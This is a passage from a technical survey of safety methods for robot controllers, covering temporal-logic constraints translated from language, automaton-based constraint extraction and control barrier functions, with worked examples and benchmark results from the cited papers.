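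Robot ontologies are another possible source. An ontology is a machine-readable catalogue of kinds of things and the relations between them. It might record that a knife is sharp and that a grill is a source of heat. To turn such facts into a rule like "never hold a sharp object near a person", somebody has to decide what the robot ought to do and connect "sharp" and "near" to things the robot can measure.

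The third source, which has grown quickly with language models, is translation from ordinary sentences. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, used GPT-4 to turn worded constraints into LTL for robots whose plans also came from a language model. Their translator picks out the objects and places in a sentence, replaces them with letters, translates the remaining skeleton and then puts in names from a fixed vocabulary. "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" becomes

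¬grabbed(pie) U in(salmon, freezer)

The formula uses the until operator, so it also requires the fish to go in eventually, which the English sentence doesn't seem to require. Elsewhere, Yang and colleagues translate the same pattern with weak until, which is closer to the English sentence.

The tests used simulated household tasks with one to five constraints each. One set of constraints concerned only the order in which the robot visits rooms, and the other also covered handling objects. Experts read and corrected the formulas in one condition but not in another. The safety rate is the share of runs in which the robot broke no constraint.

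| How the robot received the constraints | Safety rate, rooms | Safety rate, objects | Task success, rooms | Task success, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not at all | 38% | 30% | 90% | 94% |
| as sentences in the prompt | 56% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| as LTL, unchecked | 84% | 94% | 76% | 88% |
| as LTL, checked by experts | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |

Even unchecked formulas worked much better than telling the language model the rules in words. But mistranslations reduced both safety and success, because a formula can be too loose or too strict. The experts' corrections account for the whole difference between the last two rows, in a system that otherwise had perfect information about the simulated objects. Yang and colleagues also reached 100 per cent safety on a physical Spot robot with up to ten constraints, but they assumed correct translations in that test, so the result doesn't measure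 the effect of translation errors.

In their paper, "safety" also covers more than the safety requirements defined earlier. One task, delivering a book, had ten constraints, of which only two were invariants ("never put book in mailbox" and "never pick up phone"). Five were liveness requirements of the form "if you have done this, you must later do that". Yang and colleagues treat the end of the run as the deadline for these, and if the robot tries to stop with one unmet, their system flags it.

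Translation has improved since GPT-4. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a translation was logically equivalent to a reference formula. The tests used three sets of sentences: 678 instructions for a mobile robot, 1,992 sentences about colours whose formulas had structures absent from the training data, and 599 commands for a mine rover.

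| Translator | Mobile robot | New formula shapes | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low setting | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' translator | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |

The first two models run in data centres, and Schön and colleagues ran each only once. Their own translator is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi. It selects answers to fixed questions, such as whether the instruction names a place to avoid and which place that is, instead of generating text. Templates like G ¬place then turn the answers into a formula, so every output is valid LTL, though it may mistranslate the instruction. The templates could express 99.4 per cent of the reference formulas for the mobile-robot instructions, so almost all of the translator's errors there came from wrong answers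 rather than missing templates.

These accuracies would be high for a convenience feature, but they are low for a safety system. If errors were independent, a knowledge base of ten rules translated at 97.2 per cent accuracy would be entirely correct about three times in four, and at 91 per cent about two times in five. Most entries have the simple form "never p", so they may be easier to translate than the averages suggest. But a language model paraphrased the rover commands, and people may phrase theirs in ways that are harder to translate.

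People therefore still check the formulas that language models write. *T3 Planner* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate instructions into signal temporal logic, and annotators familiar with formal methods then checked the syntax and meaning. This check matters because a planner given the wrong formula will pursue the wrong task, as *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one.

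An expert also has to decide whether a sentence states a fact about the world or a rule for the robot, which a test of logical equivalence cannot check. "The gripper never touches the grill" correctly translates to G ¬touch whether the speaker is describing the layout of the kitchen or giving an order. But if the formula ends up among the assumptions, the arm no longer has to meet its other requirements if it touches the grill.

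## From a formula to constraints that change during the task

A task formula joined to a knowledge base describes whole trajectories, but a robot chooses one action at a time, so its software has to work out which actions would break the formula now. Li and colleagues get this information from an automaton. They explain the method with a robot moving in a plane that contains three regions, A, B and C, and an obstacle D. The robot must visit A or B and then C. It may not enter C first, and it must always avoid D:

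(F A ∨ F B) ∧ F C ∧ (¬C U (A ∨ B)) ∧ G ¬D

The robot's state is its position, and its actions are velocities. The predicate A is true when the robot is less than a distance d from the centre of region A, and the other three predicates have the same form. "Always avoid D" is a safety invariant, but the ban on C is not, because it ends once the robot has visited A or B.

### States and edges

Software packages build the automaton automatically, but one can follow the construction by hand by working out what part of the formula remains to be satisfied after each step. At the start, the whole formula remains. After a visit to A or B that avoids C and D, only F C ∧ G ¬D remains. This is true whichever of the two regions the robot visited and however it got there, so one automaton state covers all these trajectories. If no continuation could satisfy what remains, the automaton enters the trap state.

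The example needs four states: q₀ (neither A nor B visited yet), q₁ (A or B visited), q_f (success) and the trap.

| From | To | Condition on the edge |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | q₀ | ¬A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬D |
| q₀ | q₁ | (A ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬D) ∨ (B ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬D) |
| q₀ | q_f | (A ∧ C ∧ ¬D) ∨ (B ∧ C ∧ ¬D) |
| q₀ | trap | C ∨ D |
| q₁ | q₁ | ¬C ∧ ¬D |
| q₁ | q_f | C ∧ ¬D |
| q₁ | trap | D |

Li and colleagues do not list the loop at q₁, but it is the only case left over.

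Two of the conditions at q₀ conflict if A and C overlap. A robot that enters the overlap has satisfied the until clause, which allows C at the moment A becomes true, and the table has an edge to success for this. But the trap condition, C ∨ D, is also true there. When two conditions hold at once, Li and colleagues' automaton takes the edge whose condition has the greater robustness. The robustness of "A and C and not D" is at most that of C, and the robustness of "C or D" is at least that of C. Unless the two are equal, the automaton therefore enters the trap even though the run satisfies the formula. The exact trap condition would be D ∨ (C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬B). The conflict disappears if C does not overlap A or B. A designer can record this as a fact in the knowledge base, which removes the edge from q₀ to q_f.

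The table also has no edges out of q_f. D remains off limits after the robot reaches C, so the run must end there or something must keep enforcing ¬D. Li and Belta (2019), in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*, avoided this problem by leaving "always" out of their logic. They required their simulated robot to stay inside a channel until it reached its last goal, which suits an automaton that stops at success.

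### The automaton state as memory

Suppose the robot is halfway between A and C. It should head for A if it has not yet visited A or B, and for C if it has. A controller that receives only the position cannot distinguish these two cases, so it cannot behave correctly in both.

To fix this, we give the controller the pair (s, q), where s is the robot's state and q is the automaton state. These pairs are the states of a new decision process, which has the same actions as before. The robot's state changes as before, and the automaton state follows the edge whose condition is true. This construction, called the product of the decision process and the automaton, restores the Markov assumption because the next pair depends only on the current pair and the action, however long ago the robot visited A. The automaton state serves the same purpose as the memory variable m in the lid rule, but the software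 derives it from the formula.

### Reading off the safe set

The edges into the trap state contain the constraints. At q₀ the only such edge has the condition C ∨ D. The robot avoids the trap as long as this condition is false, that is, as long as ¬C ∧ ¬D is true. Each predicate compares a distance with a threshold, so the negation gives two inequalities for the robot's position x:

‖x − x_C‖ ≥ d and ‖x − x_D‖ ≥ d

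The safe set at q₀ is therefore the whole plane except C and D. At q₁ the trap condition is D alone, so only the second inequality remains and the robot may enter C. A control barrier function corrects any action that would take the robot out of the current safe set.

The extraction turns only violations into constraints. A robot that wanders in q₀ until the episode ends fails the task but never enters the trap, so the reward has to lead the robot to A or B and then to C. Li and Belta make the same distinction between not satisfying a formula and violating it.

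Manganaris and colleagues extract safety conditions in the same way for use in training. In one of their examples, a robot must avoid an unsafe region until it reaches g₁ or g₂, and then reach g₃. Once it has reached g₁ or g₂, no safety constraint remains. They give their neural networks one output branch per distinct safety condition rather than per automaton state, because several states can share a condition.

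### Predicates the robot cannot influence

For the hot dog server, serving too early leads to the trap. Written as alternatives, the condition is

(served ∧ ¬hotdog) ∨ (served ∧ ¬customer)

"Served and no customer" is false if a customer is present or the arm has not served. The arm cannot make a customer appear, so if the constraints included "a customer is present", no action would satisfy them whenever the stand was empty. Li and colleagues therefore build constraints only from actionable predicates, those whose robustness the robot can raise through its own actions. In this example the only one is ¬served, so the arm may not serve until the automaton changes state.

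Some trap conditions contain no actionable predicate. If the rule is "no person ever enters the kitchen", the method produces no constraint, and the automaton enters the trap when somebody walks in. Such a rule belongs among the assumptions because the method cannot enforce it.

The definition also excludes some predicates that the robot can violate. Suppose an arm can knock a ketchup bottle over but cannot stand it up again. The arm cannot raise the robustness of "upright", so this predicate counts as nonactionable, and the rule G upright yields no constraint, even though the arm is the most likely cause of a violation. For a safety rule, the label should depend on whether the robot can cause the violation. Even then, the shield could not enforce the rule directly, because Li and colleagues' barrier functions use a motion model of the gripper but not of the bottle. The designer has to restate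 the rule as a minimum distance between the gripper and the bottle.

### Blocking only the nearest alternative

When a trap condition has several alternatives, the published equation constrains the robot using only the alternative with the highest robustness, which is the one closest to becoming true. In the navigation example, the robot has to avoid whichever of C and D is nearer.

A one-dimensional version shows what can go wrong. C is the set of positions below 0, D is the set of positions above 1, and the robot is at 0.45. The robustness of C is −0.45 and that of D is 0.45 − 1 = −0.55. Because C has the higher value, the only constraint is to stay at or above 0. A step of 0.6 to the right satisfies this constraint but takes the robot to 1.05, inside D.

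Limiting the step size prevents this. If the gap between two forbidden regions has width w, the farther one is always at least w/2 away, so a robot whose steps are shorter than w/2 cannot jump into it. Here the limit is 0.5. An arm that moves at 1 m/s and chooses ten actions a second covers 10 cm per step, so its forbidden regions must be more than 20 cm apart.

Kitchens are rarely arranged like that. A grill stands on a table, for example, so the gap between them is zero and no step size is small enough. A box-shaped workspace has the same problem along its edges if each face has its own predicate. If one face is 1 cm away and the adjacent face is 1.1 cm away, the equation constrains the arm only by the nearer face, and a 2 cm step can take it out through the other. "Nearest" is also poorly defined when one alternative is measured as a distance and another as a force.

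Li and colleagues mention constraining the robot by every alternative at once, which they say prevents violations "in a global sense" but may be too restrictive at times. For "C or D", this is exactly as restrictive as the formula, which forbids both regions, and the only drawback is one more inequality for the optimiser. Li and Belta's earlier method already did this, and the safe set in their worked example excludes both forbidden regions.

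### Joint conditions

The worry about restrictiveness is justified when a trap condition joins several parts with "and". For example, an arm carrying an object to a plate might follow the rule G ¬(open ∧ ¬above), which means the gripper must never be open while it is not above the plate. The arm needs to make only one part false to keep the rule, either by keeping its gripper closed or by being above the plate.

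The published equation negates every actionable part of the rule, and both parts are actionable because the arm can influence them. The resulting safe set therefore requires the gripper to be not open and above the plate. An arm holding the object in its closed gripper 30 cm short of the plate obeys the rule but is outside this set.

Control barrier functions limit how fast a margin may shrink, and the same inequality forces a negative margin back towards zero. If the chosen rate is 10 per cent per step, a margin of −30 cm has to rise to at least −27 cm in the next step, then to −24.3 cm, and so on. The correction pulls the arm towards the plate even if the controller's command was to wait or go around something. If the arm cannot move fast enough, the optimisation has no solution. The requirement that the gripper not be open still applies once the arm is above the plate, so the arm cannot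 put the object down unless the automaton has moved to a state without this constraint.

The exact trap condition for the navigation example, D ∨ (C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬B), would be no better. Whenever the second alternative was nearer than D, the equation would require the robot to be outside C and inside both A and B.

Li and Belta's method treats joint conditions differently. It negates the trap condition and writes the result as clauses that must all hold, each satisfied by any one of its options. Here the only clause is ¬open ∨ above. The method rightly keeps one option from each clause, but the equation selects the one with the lowest robustness. For the carrying arm, "not open" is already satisfied, so the equation selects "above", at −30 cm. The correction again pulls the arm towards the plate, but now nothing prevents the gripper from opening on the way and dropping the object.

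Selecting the highest robustness would fix this by keeping the gripper from opening during the journey. Above the plate, the gripper could open gradually until "above" had the larger margin, and then fully. "Lowest" may be a slip that would not have shown up in Li and Belta's worked example, because each clause there has only one option.

| Selection rule | "C or D", robot at 0.45 | "Open and not above", arm carrying an object |
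|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, nearest alternative | avoid C only | not open, and above the plate |
| Li and colleagues, all alternatives | avoid C and D | not open, and above the plate |
| Li and Belta | avoid C and D | above the plate; gripper free |
| Exact negation | avoid C and D | not open, or above the plate |

The exact version of "or" is the union of two safe sets. *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* (2025) writes it as a maximum, because at least one margin is non-negative exactly when the larger one is. The maximum has a kink where the two margins are equal, and in continuous time this can make the corrected action jump. *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (2019) points out that such kinks need no special analysis in discrete time, which Li and colleagues use for their barrier functions. But the optimiser still has to select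 which part to satisfy. *Tractable Compositions of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2020) encodes this choice with integer variables, which generally make the problem harder to solve than one with only continuous variables. Keeping the option with the highest robustness avoids integer variables but sometimes rules out safe actions.

### When a new constraint comes into force

Moving from q₀ to q₁ only removes a constraint, so a robot that was safe before the change is safe after it. Other tasks add constraints as they progress. Li and colleagues give the example of visiting A, B and C in this order without revisiting any of them. At first the robot may not enter B or C. Once it reaches A, the constraint changes to forbid A and C, but the robot is still in A. The formula has to allow the robot to leave before the constraint on A takes effect, which requires an extra automaton state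 for "still in A".

*STL-GCS* (2026) gives a general condition for such changes. Its barrier functions keep the robot safe across a switch if a set-inclusion condition holds at that instant, which in effect means that states that were safe just before the switch must still be safe just after it.

Rules containing "next" often fail this condition. In an example from *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026), a robot must always leave a coral reef within one step, written G (coral ⇒ X ¬coral). The method builds an automaton that accepts violations, then swaps its accepting and non-accepting states. The resulting automaton only has to track whether the robot's last position was in coral. If it was, the rule is broken if the next position is also in coral. The constraint therefore takes effect when the robot is already inside the reef, and if the reef is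 too wide to leave in one step, no action can satisfy it.

This rule also depends on when the automaton updates. Manganaris and colleagues update it from the robot's new state. Li and colleagues' published transition function uses the state the robot is leaving, so the automaton lags one step behind. In the navigation example, the lag only keeps C closed one step longer than necessary. In the reef, the automaton would still record clear water when the robot chose its first action, so no constraint would be in force and the robot could break the rule by staying a second step.

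Deadlines require constraints that tighten continuously. Li and colleagues' logic has no explicit time windows. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) points out this limitation in the earlier Li and Belta method, and uses a barrier function equal to the time left minus the longest time the trip could take. Suppose a robot has 20 seconds to reach a charger 6 m away. The charger can move at 0.1 m/s, so it could be 8 m away by the deadline. The robot moves at 1 m/s, but disturbances can slow it by 0.2 m/s, so the trip takes at most 10 seconds, leaving 10 seconds to spare. The robot may explore freely until the spare time runs out, and then it has to head for the charger. Yüksel and colleagues tested this only in simulation, with robots that can immediately move in any direction, which makes the travel time easy to bound.

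### Automaton size

Li and colleagues' cooking automaton has 22 states and 43 edges, and their serving automaton has 8 states and 22 edges. They warn that the size can grow quickly as formulas become more complex and knowledge bases larger. For LTLf formulas, the worst-case size of a deterministic automaton, which never has a choice of edges, is doubly exponential, as it is for recognising bad prefixes. Allowing choices reduces this to a single exponential. However, *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) reports that the smallest deterministic automata are in practice often far smaller than the nondeterministic ones that tools produce, so the worst case is a poor guide to typical formulas.

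Growth also depends on the kind of entries in the knowledge base. Entries that describe a single state, the only kind Li and colleagues' definition allows, add no states apart from the trap, because checking them requires no memory of earlier states. They only lengthen the conditions on the edges. An ordering rule such as "not C until A" needs one bit of memory. Ten such rules can have up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memory combinations, each of which may occur with each stage of the task.

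Li and colleagues suggest keeping several small automata instead, for example one for each reusable part of the task, though they do not fully develop the idea. Ten ordering rules would then need ten automata with three states each: waiting, released and violated. *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) represents a task this way, as a set of automata that must all accept the trajectory. The controller receives the current state of every automaton as input. It still has to handle every combination of states that occurs, but nobody has to construct the large automaton. Constraints are also easy to combine, because the robot only has to avoid every trap.

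But separate automata can miss a violation that follows from two requirements together. Take F A ∧ G (C ⇒ G ¬A), which requires the robot to visit A at some point and never to be in A once it has entered C. A robot that enters C first can no longer satisfy the formula, so a shield using a single automaton for the whole formula keeps the robot out of C until it has visited A. If each half has its own automaton, neither has a trap edge for entering C, so the shield doesn't stop the robot from entering C first. After that, the shield keeps the robot out of A, which it still has to visit.

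A compromise is to start with small automata and combine them only as far as necessary. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this while computing a strategy for the robot, discarding irrelevant parts before each combination. The program solved some problems that other tools could not, but in the worst case it still has to combine all the automata.

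## Control barrier functions: correcting unsafe actions

The automaton determines which states are off limits at each stage of a task, but a learned controller can still output an action that leads into one of them. Li and colleagues use control barrier functions to correct such actions before the arm carries them out. These functions limit how much of its remaining safety margin the arm may use up in one step.

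### The barrier condition

A control barrier function h gives every state a number that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it:

C = {s : h(s) ≥ 0}

For a safety invariant such as "the gripper stays more than 5 cm from the grill", the robustness of the predicate can serve as h. In discrete time, each step then has to satisfy

h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α) h(sₜ), where 0 < α ≤ 1

The constant α is the largest fraction of the margin that one step may use up. A short induction proves that a robot which starts in the safe set and always satisfies this condition never leaves it:

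1. If h(sₜ) ≥ 0, then (1 − α) h(sₜ) ≥ 0, because 1 − α is not negative, and so h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ 0.
2. Since h(s₀) ≥ 0, the same step repeated gives h(sₜ) ≥ 0 for every t.

With α = 1, the condition requires only that the next state be safe. The arm could then travel at full speed to the edge of the grill's region and stop there instantly, which no real arm can do. A smaller α limits the arm's approach speed in proportion to the distance left, so the arm slows as it nears the edge.

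The proof concerns the state the robot reaches, but the software has only a prediction of that state. The proof also assumes that some available action satisfies the condition at every step. Most practical problems with barrier functions come from these two points.

### The smallest correction

Let a be the action from the learned controller and ā the correction added to it. At each step, Li and colleagues solve this problem:

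minimise ‖ā‖²

subject to hᵢ(W₁s + W₂(a + ā)) ≥ (1 − α) hᵢ(s) for every constraint i, and ā_min ≤ ā ≤ ā_max

Here s contains only the gripper's position and opening, and W₁s + W₂(a + ā) is a linear prediction of their next values. If the learned action already satisfies every constraint, the smallest correction is zero and the arm executes that action. The correction never changes how the gripper turns, because Li and colleagues assume that collisions depend only on the gripper's position.

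A quadratic program has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly and reliably. This problem is a quadratic program if every hᵢ is linear plus a constant. The barrier functions for the outer box around the workspace meet this condition, since the distance to a flat face is linear in the gripper's position. The region around the grill was an ellipsoid, whose natural barrier function is quadratic, so its constraint is quadratic too.

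Li and colleagues write that available solvers handle both cases efficiently. That is fair for a problem with four unknowns, but keeping the gripper outside an ellipsoid is harder than keeping it inside one. The gripper can pass on either side, so the permitted positions do not form a convex set, and a solver may return the smallest correction on one side even if a smaller one exists on the other.

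The continuous-time version of the condition avoids this by limiting how fast h may fall: dh/dt ≥ −γh for some constant γ > 0. This rate is linear in the arm's velocity whatever the shape of h, so the barrier constraints are always linear for velocity commands. Li and Belta used this form. Its safety proof assumes that the correction is updated continuously, but a real controller holds each command for a whole step. If γ times the duration of a step exceeds 1, a permitted velocity can carry the arm across the boundary before the next update.

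For example, suppose the gripper may not enter a box around the grill, and let h be the gripper's distance from the box, negative inside it. If the gripper is 0.10 m away and α is 0.2, h must be at least (1 − 0.2) × 0.10 = 0.08 m after the next step, so the gripper may move at most 0.02 m closer. If the controller outputs a move of 0.05 m straight towards the box, the correction shortens it by 0.03 m.

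Suppose the controller's move also goes 0.04 m sideways, parallel to the face of the box. The correction does not change this sideways motion, because doing so would make ā longer without increasing the distance from the box. The gripper therefore keeps moving sideways while its approach slows down. If the controller keeps trying to move toward the box, the distance falls from 10 cm to 8, then 6.4, then 5.1 cm, and never reaches zero.

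The optimiser minimises the correction at each step without planning a route to the goal, so the arm can get stuck. If the controller heads straight for something behind the box, the optimiser removes the forward motion but adds no sideways motion, because that would make the correction larger. The arm then stays safely in front of the box until the episode ends.

### Tracking error

In the example, the gripper went exactly where the corrected command sent it. Suppose instead that it can end each step up to 5 mm closer to the box than intended, and that each new correction starts from its measured position. If the controller always approaches as fast as the condition allows, the worst case in millimetres is

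hₜ₊₁ = 0.8 hₜ − 5

The value that this equation leaves unchanged is h = −25, because 0.8 × (−25) − 5 = −25. The gap between hₜ and −25 shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at each step. It starts at 125, which gives

hₜ = −25 + 125 × 0.8ᵗ

This is negative once 0.8ᵗ is below 0.2. Since 0.8⁷ is 0.210 and 0.8⁸ is 0.168, the gripper can cross the boundary at the eighth step. It then settles towards a depth of 25 mm.

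| Step | h with perfect tracking (mm) | h with 5 mm error per step (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 64.0 | 55.0 |
| 4 | 41.0 | 26.2 |
| 6 | 26.2 | 7.8 |
| 7 | 21.0 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 16.8 | −4.0 |
| much later | 0 | −25.0 |

Once the gripper has crossed the boundary, the condition pulls it back by only a fraction α of its depth per step, while the errors push it in again. With an error of e per step, the final depth is e/α. A smaller α slows the approach to the boundary but increases this depth. With α = 0.1, the gripper could settle 50 mm inside.

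The repair is to add the error to the required distance:

predicted h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α) h(sₜ) + e

The true distance is at most e less than the predicted one, so it is still at least (1 − α) h(sₜ), and the proof still holds. Enlarging the box by e/α = 25 mm on every side and keeping the original condition is equivalent, which can be checked by replacing h with h − 25 in that condition. Enlarging it by only 5 mm, the error of a single step, is not enough, because the gripper could still settle 20 mm inside the original box.

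This margin reduces the arm's reach. From 100 mm away, the first step is now limited to 15 mm, and an arm that tracks perfectly stops 25 mm short of the box.

The calculation is different if errors do not carry over from one step to the next. Li and colleagues' method produces a path for the gripper, and they warn that performance depends largely on how closely the robot can follow it. If the software computes the whole path without feedback from the arm, and the arm always stays within 5 mm of that path, a 5 mm margin is enough.

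### Torque commands

A velocity command changes the arm's position within the same step, but a torque command changes its acceleration, which affects position only after the velocity has changed. Under torque control, the rate of change of h depends on the arm's current position and velocity but not on the torque, so correcting the torque cannot change whether the condition dh/dt ≥ −γh holds at that moment.

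Akella, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures*, give this as one of two main reasons why barrier functions are hard to construct. The other is that the inequality has to hold over the entire state space. They describe exponential barrier functions as a partial answer to the torque problem. For a stationary obstacle, the idea is to replace h with

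h₂ = dh/dt + k h, where k > 0

If h₂ stays at or above zero, the arm never approaches faster than k times the remaining distance. Torque directly affects the rate of change of h₂, so the optimiser can use h₂ as it used h.

With k = 2 per second, an arm 10 cm from the box may approach at up to 20 cm/s. An arm approaching at 50 cm/s from that distance is outside the new safe set, even though it has not touched anything. The motors must also be strong enough to slow the arm in time. An arm moving at the speed limit, kh, must decelerate at k²h, so from half a metre away it must be able to brake at 2 m/s². If it can't, the designer has to restrict the safe set further, to a controlled-invariant set, in which the robot can remain forever using the actions it has.

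Many systems avoid the issue by correcting velocities and leaving the torques to the arm's built-in joint controllers. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) do this for a seven-joint arm in *VLPSA*, and state that their guarantee applies to the real dynamics only if the arm tracks the commanded velocities well enough. In their simulations, the arm sometimes failed to do this when it touched the simplified shapes that the simulator uses to compute contacts. The contact forces disturbed the tracking, and the error could carry the arm into the object itself.

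### When no action satisfies every constraint

A velocity-controlled arm that is inside all its safe sets can satisfy any number of barrier conditions for stationary obstacles by staying still, because each h then keeps its value, which is at least (1 − α)h. The conditions can conflict when an obstacle moves, when the arm is already outside one of the sets, or when the conditions include a margin for error.

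The margin from the grill example is enough to cause one. Suppose the gripper is in a 40 mm gap between two forbidden boxes. Its distances from them, h₁ and h₂, always add up to 40 mm. After the next step, the distances must be at least 0.8h₁ + 5 and 0.8h₂ + 5, which add up to 0.8 × 40 + 10 = 42 mm, so no movement satisfies both conditions. The gap would have to be at least 50 mm wide, 25 mm for each box.

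Speed limits can also leave the optimiser without a solution. Say a person's hand is 2 cm from the gripper and moving towards it at 0.5 m/s, and the controller acts ten times a second. The hand covers 5 cm in one step, and the condition requires 1.6 cm to remain, so the gripper has to retreat 4.6 cm, at 0.46 m/s. If the arm's top speed is 0.25 m/s, the problem has no solution, and no choice of α would help for long because the hand is faster than the arm.

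The limits in Li and colleagues' problem apply only to the correction. If the controller outputs a 10 cm step towards the grill and the correction can be at most 5 cm, the arm still moves at least 5 cm towards the grill. To be able to stop the arm, the correction range must be at least as large as the range of the learned actions. Yüksel and colleagues limit the sum of the learned action and the correction, which matches what the motors can do.

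Several methods let the optimiser return an action when no solution satisfies every constraint. Li and Belta use a second kind of constraint, which draws the robot towards its goal, and let the optimiser violate it for a very large penalty. The barrier constraints stay strict, so the optimiser gives up progress when it conflicts with safety, but there is still no solution when two barriers conflict. Yüksel and colleagues relax the barrier constraint, so the optimiser always returns an action, but that action may violate the constraint.

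*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an emergency stop when no safe action exists. Stopping is a good response to the narrow gap, but the hand continues to approach after the robot stops.

An optimiser can handle many constraints quickly. Wilkinson and colleagues place 679 sample points on the robot and the object it holds, with two constraints for each point. Their optimiser solves the resulting problem in about 1.4 ms on average, less time than the software takes to compute the barrier functions from its map of the surroundings.

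### Timed visits

Yüksel and colleagues' deadline barrier measures spare time instead of distance. Real tasks often involve several visits, and a robot that has just enough time for each one separately may not have enough for all of them. Their sequential barriers deal with this by giving each visit i in a planned order its own function:

bᵢ = (time left for visit i) − (longest possible route through visits 1 to i) / (u_max − d_max)

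Here u_max is the robot's top speed and d_max is the most a disturbance can slow it down. The optimiser enforces the condition for the smallest bᵢ.

In the earlier charger example, the robot had 20 seconds to travel up to 8 m at a speed of at least 0.8 m/s, which left at least 10 seconds to spare. Suppose it must also reach an inspection point up to 12 m from the charger within 30 seconds. Travelling the full 20 m can take 20/0.8 = 25 seconds, which leaves only 5 seconds to spare, so the second deadline determines when the robot must stop exploring and leave for the charger.

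The software first searches for an order of visits that is feasible in the worst case. Among feasible orders, Yüksel and colleagues prefer those with fewer repeated visits, because these leave the robot more time to pursue its reward. Each episode starts from a state where a feasible order exists. If the task allows either of two chargers, the software switches to whichever has the higher barrier value.

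All this depends on strong assumptions about motion. The robot must be a single integrator, meaning its velocity is the commanded velocity plus a disturbance with a known limit. The targets may follow unknown routes, but their top speeds must be known and the robot must be able to observe their positions. Yüksel and colleagues suggest allowing for turning time in robots that cannot move sideways, but leave the analysis to others. An arm would be harder still, since the time it needs to reach a point depends on all its joints and any obstacles in the way.

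Simulated tests of the method used a robot that earned reward by watching a goal region. In one task, each episode lasted 300 steps, and the robot had to visit one of two moving chargers within every window of 90 steps. It met this requirement at a rate of 99.56 per cent over all of training, including the early stages when the learned controller was still poor. A robot trained without the requirement earned more reward, since it never had to leave the goal region.

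The other task had more deadlines. The robot had to reach one randomly moving target within 60 steps and stay with it for 10, do the same with a second target between steps 150 and 180, and visit a charger every 110 steps. The success rate fell to 95.2 per cent.

Yüksel and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to late arrivals. When the speed limit makes the barrier condition impossible to meet, the optimiser relaxes it by an amount ε, and they prove that b then stays above −ε/γ. This bound has the same form as the final depth e/α in the grill example, with lateness in place of distance. But ε depends on how much relaxation the optimiser needs, so a designer can't use the theorem to predict how late the robot might be. A bounded delay in reaching a charger is also much easier to accept than a bounded intrusion into a person's workspace. Their logic can express avoidance as well as visits,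 but neither task included a region to avoid.

Akella and colleagues construct a time-dependent barrier in a different way, from one demonstration that satisfies the formula. If the demonstration has a robustness of 4 cm, and moving the trajectory by 1 cm changes the robustness by at most 1 cm, then every trajectory that stays within 4 cm of the demonstration also satisfies the formula. With x for the robot's state and d(t) for the demonstrated state at time t, the barrier function for this case is

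h(x, t) = 0.04² − ‖x − d(t)‖²

This handles a whole formula at once, including its deadlines, but it confines the robot to a narrow tube with a fixed timetable, which leaves a learning algorithm little to explore. The proof also holds only if commands can change every part of the state directly, which excludes torque control, and it sets no limit on how large those commands may be.

### A constraint layer for pretrained controllers

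Li and colleagues trained their controller with the corrections in place. Vision-language-action models are too expensive to retrain for every new safety rule, so a correction that works on a finished model is useful. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such a constraint layer, AEGIS, which they describe as the first to combine control barrier functions with these models.

The barrier needs an obstacle with a position and a shape, whereas the model receives only images and a sentence. The layer obtains the obstacle in several steps:

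1. A vision-language model (GLM-4.5V) receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the single object most likely to be in the way, for example "red milk carton".
2. An object detector finds that object in the image, and depth measurements from two viewpoints turn it into a cloud of points in space.
3. The software discards the 20 per cent of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest cluster, and fits the smallest ellipsoid around it.
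4. At every step, a quadratic program finds the action closest to the model's own that keeps this ellipsoid apart from a second one around the gripper.

The barrier function is the distance from the obstacle's ellipsoid to a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid. As long as such a plane separates the two, they cannot overlap. The software can rotate the plane around the gripper to find a better separation, which makes the correction less restrictive. The correction has only one linear constraint and takes 0.356 ms per step to solve, under 2 per cent of the control cycle. The chosen rate, α = 0.5, lets the distance fall by roughly half in each step.

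Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the layer has identified the right object and both ellipsoids completely enclose what they represent. Naming the object from the instruction matters because a barrier around the bowl would stop the robot from picking it up. But it also makes the safety rule depend on the vision-language model's answer being correct, whereas in the systems with a temporal-logic formula, a person decides what the robot must avoid.

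SafeLIBERO, a test set built to evaluate the layer, adds obstacles to 16 simulated tasks from an existing benchmark, either close to the target object or across the robot's path. It has 32 scenarios, each run 50 times. Without the layer, the model π0.5 avoided every collision in 17.1 per cent of runs. With it, that rose to 68.9 per cent, and task success rose from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent. Success improved because the unprotected arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid or blocked the target. When the robot could move its gripper but not rotate it, the layer avoided collisions in 77.9 per cent of runs.

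Hu and colleagues also ran two tasks on a physical Franka arm, each with two arrangements of obstacles. They report that the unprotected model hit the obstacles and the protected one avoided them, but they give no quantitative results for these runs.

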